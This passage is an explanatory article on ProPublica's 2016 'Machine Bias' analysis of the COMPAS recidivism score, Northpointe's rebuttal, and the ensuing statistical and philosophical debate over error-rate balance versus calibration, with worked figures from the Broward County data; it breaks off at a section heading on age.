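# ProPublica's 2016 "Machine Bias" investigation and the dispute over the COMPAS risk score

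## What did ProPublica find in the COMPAS scores, and how did Northpointe answer?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that American courts, jails and probation agencies use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend and what kinds of help that person may need. It is made by Northpointe, which has done business as equivant since January 2017. In May 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit American newsroom, published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and called the software biased against Black people. Northpointe replied in July 2016 that the same data showed no such bias. The two sides largely agreed on the counts but disagreed about which ratio of those counts measures fairness. Their dispute helped start a wider movement for fairness in algorithms.

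### The tool and its use in Broward County

Tim Brennan, who taught statistics at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Traverse City, Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the ProPublica article that began the dispute, reports that Brennan wanted to improve on the Level of Service Inventory, a Canadian risk score that he thought weak, and to cover the major theories of why people commit crimes. The COMPAS form is therefore long, with 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions cover whether a parent ever went to jail, how many friends take illegal drugs, and whether the defendant agrees that a hungry person has a right to steal. The form has no question about race. Besides risk scores, the software produces ratings on nearly two dozen "criminogenic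 needs", such as substance abuse and social isolation, which bear on treatment and supervision.

Most of those questions have no effect on the risk score. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that its risk assessment has six inputs and that the vast majority of the 137 items are needs factors. The day before *Machine Bias* appeared, Northpointe told the reporters that the formula included education and employment, but it withheld the exact calculations as proprietary. Brennan also told them that a score becomes less accurate if it leaves out items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness. The score may therefore treat racial groups differently even though no question asks about race.

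COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores rank defendants against a reference population, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending.

Broward County took up COMPAS in 2008. Its jails were crowded and under a court-appointed monitor, and the sheriff's office chose to score arrested people, instead of building another jail, so that judges could see who posed little enough risk to go home before trial. From then on nearly everyone arrested in the county received scores soon after booking, apart from people charged with murder and other capital crimes, who could not get pretrial release anyway. Researchers at Florida State University, Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010), in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, evaluated the tool for the sheriff. They judged its predictive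 accuracy equivalent across races, as Angwin and colleagues recount, but did not look at whether it sorted the races differently into low and high risk. That gap is the one ProPublica set out to fill. (COMPAS remains in use elsewhere: a New Mexico jail is the subject of a 2026 study, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*.)

### How ProPublica built its data

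According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 from the sheriff's office. They discarded assessments made at parole, probation or other stages, because the county used the tool mainly for pretrial release, and that left 11,757 people. They then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. They used jail and state prison records to determine when each person was behind bars. Misspelled names and mistyped birth dates produced some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found an error rate of 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

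ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest or charge within two years of the score, for a crime that came after the one that led to the assessment. It did not count traffic tickets, some municipal ordinance violations or arrests for missing a court date. It took the two-year window from Northpointe's own guide for practitioners. This measure leaves out crimes that don't lead to an arrest or charge, and it includes some arrests of people who committed no crime.

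For its main tables, ProPublica kept the 7,214 defendants for whom it believed it had two full years of information (a later reanalysis found an error in that filter). Of these, 3,696 were Black and 2,454 were white. ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because Northpointe's guide said that medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones.

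Black defendants:

| COMPAS rating | No new arrest | New arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 990 | 532 | 1,522 |
| Higher risk (5–10) | 805 | 1,369 | 2,174 |
| Total | 1,795 | 1,901 | 3,696 |

White defendants:

| COMPAS rating | No new arrest | New arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 1,139 | 461 | 1,600 |
| Higher risk (5–10) | 349 | 505 | 854 |
| Total | 1,488 | 966 | 2,454 |

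Every rate in the dispute comes from these eight counts.

| Rate | How to calculate it | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | people with a new arrest, as a share of everyone | 51.4% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39.4% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate | people rated higher risk, as a share of those with no new arrest | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | people rated low, as a share of those with a new arrest | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
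| Positive predictive value (PPV) | people with a new arrest, as a share of those rated higher risk | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |
| Negative predictive value | people with no new arrest, as a share of those rated low | 65.0% (990 of 1,522) | 71.2% (1,139 of 1,600) |

The false positive and false negative rates are calculated among people with the same outcome, while the two predictive values are calculated among people with the same rating. Statisticians call it error-rate balance when two groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, and predictive parity when they have the same PPV.

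ProPublica based its case on the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, Black defendants had been rated higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, nearly half of the white defendants had been rated low-risk, a larger share than among Black defendants. ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for prior record, age, sex and later rearrest, and interpreted the result as showing that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score.

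The racial disparity in false positives remained when ProPublica stopped counting medium scores as higher risk and counted only scores of 8 to 10. The false positive rate fell to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The gap shrank from 21 to 11 percentage points, but the rate for Black defendants went from about twice the rate for white defendants to about three times.

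ProPublica's claim about the tool's overall accuracy was weaker. *Machine Bias* said that 61 percent of predictions were correct and called this somewhat better than a coin flip. But 61 percent is the PPV for all defendants together. Counting low ratings as well, the tool sorted 65 percent of people correctly. The comparison with a coin flip was also off, because a coin flip would have had a PPV of about 45 percent, the share of the whole sample with a new arrest, rather than 50 percent.

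Violent crime was harder to forecast. COMPAS has a separate score for it, and only 20 percent of the people rated medium or high risk on that score had a new arrest for a violent offense during the follow-up period. The rate was about 8 percent among people rated low risk and about 11 percent in the whole sample, so the score did separate more dangerous people from less dangerous ones. The false positive rate was again about twice as high for Black defendants (38 percent) as for white defendants (18 percent).

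### Northpointe's rebuttal

Northpointe had disputed the analysis in a letter before ProPublica published it. On July 8, 2016, the company released its full answer, a 37-page paper by William Dieterich and colleagues titled *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. Northpointe argued that ProPublica had chosen the wrong ratios and that the right ones showed no bias. It did not claim that ProPublica had miscounted.

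Northpointe preferred to compare positive predictive value (PPV). On this view, the score treats people alike if a higher-risk rating carries about the same chance of rearrest regardless of who receives it. In *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, an independent study of the exchange, the law and criminology scholar Hamilton (2019) gives Northpointe's figures as 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, the same as ProPublica's. Northpointe argued that a judge or probation officer has a rating in hand but does not yet know who will reoffend, so a rate that starts from whether people reoffended is "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

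Northpointe's second measure was the AUC, or area under the curve: the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Northpointe reported 0.69 for both Black and white defendants and called this "accuracy equity". But each AUC compares people only with others of their own race. If Northpointe added one point to every Black defendant's score, their order and their AUC would stay the same (as long as nobody was already at the top of the scale), but many more of them would be classed as higher risk. Equal AUCs can therefore occur alongside the disparity that ProPublica reported, and even with a deliberately biased score.

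Northpointe's third argument concerned base rates. In the Broward data, 51 percent of Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 39 percent of white defendants. Northpointe argued that an unbiased score will give higher ratings more often to the group with more rearrests, so more of that group's members will be rated higher risk but not rearrested. It attributed the unequal false positive rates to this difference, not to a fault in the tool. Mathematicians soon proved that the conflict between the two standards applies to risk scores generally.

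The rebuttal also correctly made a narrower complaint, that a row label in the *Machine Bias* table was misleading. The row, "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", gave 23.5 percent for white defendants and 44.9 percent for African Americans. These are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been labeled higher risk. Most readers would take them as the shares of defendants labeled higher risk who did not reoffend, which were actually 41 percent for white defendants (349 of 854) and 37 percent for Black defendants (805 of 2,174). That reading therefore gives the wrong percentages and makes the rate look higher for Black defendants when it was higher for white defendants.

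Northpointe called ProPublica's rates "model errors" and its own "target population errors", presenting this as a standard statistical distinction. Hamilton could find neither term in the company's earlier public documents on COMPAS. She also points out that false positive and false negative rates are ordinary measures of a test's performance and are used to calculate the AUC. Northpointe's 2017 guide for practitioners, she adds, cited similar error rates in a California county as evidence of fairness. The company was therefore wrong to call such rates improper, but this criticism does not refute its case for also looking at the PPV.

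Predictive parity was not exact either. Hamilton found that the four-point difference in PPV and the six-point difference in negative predictive value were both statistically significant. Among defendants with the same rating, whether low or higher risk, Black defendants were arrested again somewhat more often than white defendants. If arrests are a fair measure of reoffending, these gaps do not suggest that the ratings overstated the risk of Black defendants.

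### A test borrowed from psychology

In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers with no stake in COMPAS, largely sided with Northpointe in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They wrote that they were neither advocating for COMPAS nor endorsing risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a faulty study would turn policymakers against risk assessment in general, which they thought could help reduce imprisonment.

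Their main objection was that ProPublica had not used an existing standard test for bias. Psychologists who design school and employment tests call a test biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups, not merely because one group scores higher on average. They fit a line relating scores to results and check whether its slope (how fast the result changes as the score rises) or its intercept (whether one group's line sits above the other's) depends on group membership. If either does, the test has predictive bias.

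Flores and colleagues ran this test on ProPublica's own file, limited to 5,278 Black and white defendants. Each additional point on the COMPAS scale multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.30, after adjustment for age and sex. The term that would have revealed a different slope for Black defendants was 0.99, where 1 means no difference. The term for a different starting level was 1.09, also too close to 1 to be statistically significant. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. The rearrest rates at each level of risk show the same thing without any modelling:

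| COMPAS rating | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

This is good evidence that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. The evidence for the violence score is less clear. Among people rated high on it, 47 percent of Black defendants and 38 percent of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offense. The paper marks the race term as not significant there too, but its fit statistics suggest that it is significant. Adding race to the model improves the chi-square by about 5.2, and an improvement of 3.8 is enough at the usual 5 percent level.

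The test could not remove the unequal error rates. Flores and colleagues recalculated them and found false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, close to ProPublica's result. When only high scores were counted, the rates were 14 and 5 percent. Flores and colleagues correctly stressed that false positives fall when the cutoff is raised, but the ratio between the groups again rose, to nearly three. They denied that the unequal rates were a sign of bias.

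They also objected that Northpointe had developed its recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial, and they thought this alone discredited the study. This is an odd reason to fault ProPublica, because Broward County was giving these scales to pretrial defendants and passing the results to judges. The reporters studied the tool as the county used it, so if the population was the wrong one, the problem lay with the county's practice.

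### ProPublica's reply

ProPublica had already answered Northpointe in July with a general article and a technical response, both in ProPublica's *July 2016 Archive* (2016). In the general article, ProPublica accepted that about 60 percent of people rated higher risk in both groups were arrested again. It argued that a judge may care most about how often a rating proves right, but a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly labeled, which was much greater for Black defendants. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman of Columbia University, who said that a system could look unbiased to the person passing sentence and biased to the person receiving it. This is ProPublica's best point, and Northpointe's remark about practical use does not answer it, because people can have a legitimate interest in how a practice treats them even if no official can act on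 the error rate in a single case.

Other parts of the reply are less convincing. The article noted that COMPAS rated 59 percent of Black defendants higher risk, while 51 percent had a new arrest; for white defendants, the figures were 35 and 39 percent. It concluded that the software put too many Black defendants and too few white defendants in the higher-risk group. But this comparison depends on the cutoff score. In the file that Flores and colleagues used, only 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants scored 8 or above, far below each group's rearrest rate. With a cutoff of 8, the same reasoning would imply that COMPAS underestimates risk for both groups.

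The article also repeated the confusion that Northpointe had complained about. It stated that 45 percent of Black defendants rated higher risk "were misclassified", compared with 23 percent of white defendants with similar scores. Those are the false positive rates, but the article named the wrong group as the denominator. The correct figures for people rated higher risk are 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants.

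ProPublica answered Northpointe's points one by one in its technical response. It addressed the choice of cutoff by citing its result for high scores alone. It conceded that four cases in one of its files had overlapping time intervals, but these made no difference to the results. It also objected that Northpointe had illustrated the AUC with smoothed curves, although COMPAS scores are whole numbers, and that the smoothing hid differences between the groups.

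ProPublica made a plain mistake in its answer on base rates. It used the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with a new arrest who had a higher-risk rating, divided by the share of people without a new arrest who had that rating. The ratio is 2.23 for white defendants (52.3 percent divided by 23.5 percent) and 1.61 for Black defendants (72.0 percent divided by 44.9 percent). ProPublica concluded from these ratios that, among defendants with higher scores, a white defendant is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant.

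A likelihood ratio does not give a person's chance of rearrest. It gives the factor by which a rating changes the odds, so the result also depends on the odds before anyone saw the rating:

odds after the rating = odds before the rating × likelihood ratio

Among Black defendants, 1,901 had a new arrest and 1,795 did not, so the starting odds were 1.06 to 1. Multiplying by 1.61 gives about 1.70 to 1, or a 63 percent chance. Among white defendants, the starting odds were 966 to 1,488, or 0.65 to 1. Multiplying by 2.23 gives about 1.45 to 1, or a 59 percent chance. A Black defendant with a higher-risk rating was therefore slightly more likely to have a new arrest than a white defendant with the same rating, as ProPublica's own methodology article had reported in May. The conclusion in the technical response would follow only if both groups had the same base rate, and Northpointe had accused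 ProPublica of neglecting base rates.

The likelihood ratios do support the more modest claim that a higher-risk rating was more informative about white defendants than about Black defendants. It raised the estimated chance of rearrest from 39 to 59 percent for a white defendant and from 51 to 63 percent for a Black defendant. ProPublica had seen a similar pattern in a separate analysis of how soon people were rearrested. White defendants with high scores were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as white defendants with low scores, while the multiple for Black defendants was 2.99. That difference narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and Flores and colleagues criticized the reporters for treating it as established.

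## Can a score meet both standards of fairness, and which should give way?

When two groups are rearrested at different rates, no realistic score can meet both standards exactly. If a higher-risk rating carries the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants, the score's error rates for the two groups must differ. Researchers proved several versions of this result within months of *Machine Bias*, and the dispute then turned to the ethical question of which standard matters more.

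### Why unequal base rates force the error rates apart

The proof for a two-way rating, low or higher risk, takes a few lines. Suppose a share p of a group has a new arrest. People correctly rated higher risk make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. People wrongly rated higher risk make up (1 − p) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The PPV fixes the proportion between them: for every correct higher-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Therefore

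(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by 1 − p gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the COMPAS results:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The Broward counts fit it, as they must:

| Group | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
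| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

(ProPublica published the Black rate as 44.9 percent.)

Now suppose someone adjusts the ratings of white defendants until they have the Black group's PPV of 0.63 and its false negative rate of 0.28. White defendants keep their own base rate of 0.394. Their false positive rate becomes

(0.394/0.606) × (0.37/0.63) × 0.72 ≈ 0.275

or 27.5 percent, against 44.8 percent for Black defendants. The gap shrinks from 21 points to 17 but cannot close, because the groups still differ in p/(1 − p), the odds of a new arrest. Those odds are 1.63 times as high among Black defendants, so their false positive rate is 1.63 times as high too. In the real data it was 1.91 times as high. The difference arises because COMPAS flagged 72 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest but only 52 percent of the white ones, an effect that the slightly higher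 PPV for Black defendants partly offset.

Equal error rates would make the PPVs unequal. If white defendants had the Black group's false positive and false negative rates, their PPV would be 51 percent, against 63 percent for Black defendants, so a "higher risk" rating would mean a different level of risk depending on the defendant's race. The tool could instead have a PPV of 63 percent and a false positive rate of 27.5 percent in both groups, but it would then have to give a low-risk rating to 56 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, compared with 28 percent of the white ones.

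Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates affect punishment. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a penalty, then among people who would not reoffend, the average penalties for Black and white defendants differ by that amount times the gap in false positive rates. At the Broward rates, if the rating added 100 days in jail, Black defendants in this group would serve about 21 days more on average than white defendants. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, and in those cases a high rating may be a benefit.

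### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, 60 percent of the people with a score of 0.6 have a new arrest, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with a new arrest have the same average score in both groups.
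- **Balance for the negative class:** people with no new arrest have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores with many levels. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, but if each level has the same rearrest rate in both groups, one can replace the level with that rate and apply the theorem.

According to the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. To see why, let x be the average score of people with a new arrest and y the average score of people without one. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, because at every level the scores add up to the number of people with a new arrest. So in each group

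(1 − p)y + px = p

which is the same as y + p(x − y) = p. Write this once for each group, with base rates p₁ and p₂, and subtract:

(p₁ − p₂)(x − y) = p₁ − p₂

If the base rates differ, we can divide by p₁ − p₂ to get x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0. This means everyone who will be arrested again gets a 1 and everyone else gets a 0. If the base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same number, though that score would be useless.

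The proof applies to a judge's private estimates as well as to software, because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced. It holds even if the scorer knows the true probability for each type of person. But better prediction narrows the gap between the groups. The equation above gives y = p × (1 − (x − y)), where x − y measures how well the score separates the two outcomes. With the Broward base rates and a separation of 0.25 in each group, Black defendants with no new arrest would average 0.39 and white defendants 0.30. With a separation of 0.75, the averages would be 0.13 and 0.10.

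### How much compromise is possible

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a score that comes close to meeting all three conditions must either predict almost perfectly or apply to groups with almost equal base rates. This still leaves room for compromise, because a policymaker may accept gaps that a mathematician would not call close. With Broward's base rates, for example, Chouldechova's identity permits these figures:

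| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 21 points |
| False negative rate | 33% | 42% | 9 points | 20 points |
| PPV | 64% | 56% | 8 points | 4 points |

COMPAS could produce these rates only if it ranks people by risk accurately enough. Moving toward them would also require a higher cutoff for Black defendants than for white defendants.

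*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on real data in which many models came close to satisfying the conflicting measures once researchers tolerated a small disparity. Requiring calibration leaves less room for compromise. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) recounts Pleiss and colleagues' finding that a calibrated score can satisfy a relaxed version of one error-rate condition but not both, and even that means replacing some of the predictions with random ones. Zehlike and colleagues instead construct three versions of a score, each of which meets one condition, and blend them according to weights that the user chooses. Their method, which they tried on the COMPAS data, cannot fully meet all three conditions at once.

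Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration to a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets Spanning, and a score can meet it and have equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. But when base rates differ, an imperfect score that does both must still violate calibration, so the same score would not mean the same thing for both groups.

### One threshold for everyone, or one for each group

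A decision to jail someone before trial also affects potential victims. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) asked how much public safety a court would give up by equalizing outcomes between races. Their measure counts the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtracts a fixed penalty, c, for each person detained. Detaining someone whose probability of violent crime is r therefore adds r − c on average, so the best rule by this measure is to detain everyone whose r is above c and release everyone whose r is below it, regardless of race.

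If the court also demands equal false positive rates, the best rule generally has a separate threshold for each group. The court might detain white defendants at a risk of 10 percent but Black defendants only at 20 percent. A Black defendant could then go home while an equally risky white defendant stayed in jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected American courts to subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, their most demanding constitutional test.

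The argument for a single threshold follows almost directly from the chosen measure, which treats every detention as equally harmful and ignores long-term effects. The estimates of the harm other rules would do in practice are more informative. The researchers used ProPublica's Broward data on 3,377 Black and white defendants to build their own model of violent rearrest within two years, leaving out race. They then compared rules that each detained 30 percent of defendants. In the table, "low risk" means that the single-threshold rule would have released the person.

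| Constraint | Share of detained people who are low risk | Added violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

These estimates treat arrests as a record of crime, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have disputed that fairness costs this much.

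The single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people who had no arrest for a violent crime, the figures were 32 percent and 14 percent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the harm without separate thresholds: a court could gather better data, raise the threshold for everyone, or replace jail with supervision in the community so that mistakes do less damage.

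### Why the same rule can produce different error rates

A single threshold can yield unequal error rates even when two groups have the same base rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end. The same threshold produced a higher false positive rate in that population. A false positive rate depends on how risk is spread across the group, so it does not show where the decision-maker set the threshold.

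The philosopher Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, illustrates this with coins. Each person receives a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads and then goes at random to room A or room B. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels:

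| Result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PPV | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The base rates are equal, and the predictions are based on the best possible evidence, without regard to room. The error rates differ only because room B has more coins whose outcomes are hard to predict. Hedden considers this predictor perfectly fair and concludes that fairness cannot require equal error rates. The same example counts against predictive parity, the measure Northpointe preferred, because the PPV is 75 percent in one room and 60 percent in the other. Hedden examines eleven statistical measures and rules out all except calibration as requirements of fairness.

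Defendants differ from the coins in Hedden's example in ways that matter for fairness. *People are not coins*, Hertweck's (2023) summary of a paper with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, argues in response that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, whereas a defendant's risk score is based on the records of other people who share some of the same traits. Race is also unlike a randomly assigned room, because past oppression has shaped both the traits in the records and the way people behave. Hedden acknowledges the differences between rooms and race but correctly points out that one counterexample is enough to defeat a universal requirement. His example does not, however, rule out a narrower requirement that applies only to predictions about people in groups with a history of mistreatment.

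### What calibration can hide

Kleinberg and colleagues give a good practical argument for calibration. If a score means different things for two groups, anyone who relies on it has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But a calibrated score can still be used to discriminate, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with an invented example. Suppose 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants will reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent. An official who wants to free every white defendant uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent. The official ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20 percent. Each score is accurate on average, but the court detains only Black defendants.

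This kind of bias could therefore be present even though Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS scores predicted about equally well for both races. Corbett-Davies and colleagues knew of no evidence that any organization had done this on purpose, but warned that carelessness could have a similar effect. Their own model ranked Broward defendants slightly better than COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73, so COMPAS had left some useful information unused. Ruling out such bias requires inspecting the formula and its inputs as well as the results.

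Calibration also depends on which groups one compares. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts Hu's 2025 argument that no imperfect score can be calibrated for every possible group. Among people with the same score, some will have a new arrest and some will not, so one can always pick out subgroups with different rates. The problem also arises in practice. Chouldechova cites early findings that the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a federal tool, was calibrated by race but not by gender. Hu's argument weakens the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone, although a defender of calibration can answer that some groups, such as races, matter more than others.

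### The case for looking at error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Hellman (2020) argues that Northpointe's measure, predictive parity, has a different purpose from ProPublica's. Predictive parity helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant. Fairness usually concerns what people do, and what they should do also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should hold John liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one.

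Hellman therefore uses the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate to gauge how a tool balances the two errors. In the Broward data, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants (44.8 divided by 28.0) and 0.5 for white defendants (23.5 divided by 47.7). The tool appears to give less weight to false positives for Black defendants than for white defendants.

Hellman concedes that this appearance is misleading. The ratio varies with the mix of people in a group even if everyone faces the same standard. In Hedden's example it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. She regards a difference in the ratio as grounds for suspicion, not as unfairness in itself, and so as a reason for officials to check whether the data are biased and whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. Her example of compounding is a parole board that keeps people in prison longer because they were abused as children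 and abused people reoffend more often. Even if the prediction is accurate, the board is using the abuse they suffered to justify a further burden on them.

One objection is that the difference in base rates already gives officials reason to investigate, whatever the error rates are. Hellman answers that the error rates show how this difference affects people, and so make it matter more. Her separation of belief from action is harder to defend, because judges act on what they believe. If the error rates were equal in the example above, a higher-risk rating would mean a 63 percent chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and a 51 percent chance for a white defendant. A judge who treated the two ratings alike would be jailing white defendants on weaker evidence.

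Hedden and Hellman both deny that unequal error rates are enough to make a tool unfair, but accept that they can be evidence of unfairness. They differ mainly over calibration, which Hedden thinks fairness may require and Hellman sees mostly as a guide to what to believe. On either view, the unequal error rates ProPublica found justified a closer look at COMPAS but did not prove that it was biased.

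Hellman's preferred remedy is to make scores more accurate. She argues that American law sometimes allows a formula to use race to set the weight of other facts. For instance, if unstable housing predicted reoffending only among white defendants, the formula could count it only for them.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Philosophers still disagree about which measure should take priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 proposal by Babic and Johnson King, who hold that fairness requires equal care for each group. Like Hellman, they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. There is reason for caution about enforcing any such measure, since Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), identifies cases in which fairness constraints on decision rules leave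 some subgroups significantly worse off.

Recent mathematical work extends the conflict beyond the measures in the COMPAS dispute. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can match on every listed measure and still differ in some other way. Approximate fairness remains possible, with some loss of predictive power. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behavior in response to how an algorithm classifies them. Accounting for these changes can avoid the statistical conflict, but the underlying trade-offs remain.

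A 2026 survey, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes that no measure of fairness is perfect and that practitioners must make an explicit ethical choice suited to each setting. Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that AI policy documents lack concrete standards and rarely explain how to choose between competing versions of fairness.

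## What can the Broward County records show about racial bias?

The Broward County records show that Black defendants tended to get higher COMPAS scores than white defendants of similar age and criminal record. They cannot show how much of that gap is bias, because they lack many of the answers used to calculate the score and because they track arrests, which may not reflect crime equally across races. ProPublica also made an error when it built its main file. Correcting it lowers the positive predictive values and raises the negative predictive values that Northpointe relied on, but does not change the unequal false positive rates.

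### The 45 percent figure

Raw error rates don't account for differences in age and criminal record between racial groups. To adjust for these, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to data on 6,172 defendants. It modeled whether a defendant received a higher-risk rating, based on race, sex, age, number of prior offenses, the seriousness of the current charge, and whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica wrote that this test had "isolated the effect of race" and that Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to be predicted to commit a future crime.

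The model's coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. Logistic regression uses the logarithm of the odds, so a Black defendant's odds of a higher-risk rating were e^0.477, or 1.61, times those of an otherwise identical white defendant. The corresponding ratio of probabilities depends on the baseline probability. The 45 percent figure uses the baseline for the model's reference person, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no later arrest. His predicted chance of a higher-risk rating is 17.9 percent. For a Black man with the same record, it is 25.9 percent, or 1.45 times as high.

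For other people the same coefficient implies a different ratio. These figures are for men with a felony charge and no later arrest:

| Age and record | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 45, no prior offenses | 17.9% | 25.9% | 1.45 |
| 25 to 45, five prior offenses | 45.5% | 57.3% | 1.26 |
| Under 25, five prior offenses | 75.5% | 83.3% | 1.10 |

"45 percent more likely" is therefore too high for many of the defendants it seemed to describe.

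Northpointe called the model a "reverse" regression, because it works backward from later arrests to the score, and said it was misspecified, meaning it had the wrong form. ProPublica replied that it was testing whether race was related to the score after allowing for other factors, not trying to predict who would reoffend. The racial gap in scores remained even with later arrests in the model.

This reply justifies the direction of the regression but not the claim to have isolated the effect of race. The file has no answers about schooling, work or drug use, although Northpointe had told the reporters that education and employment were part of the formula. If more Black defendants than white defendants were out of work and joblessness predicted arrest, an accurate score would be higher for Black defendants even after ProPublica's adjustments. Including later arrests does not remove the problem,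 because many people at high risk happen not to be arrested again within two years.

ProPublica also wrote that, after corrections for age, sex and prior crimes, Black defendants with higher scores were less risky than comparable white defendants. Its published survival model, which tracks how soon people were arrested again, does not support this. The model does not correct for any of those factors, and its estimated arrest rate is about 9 percent higher for high-scoring Black defendants than for high-scoring white defendants.

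### How much of the gap is due to age?

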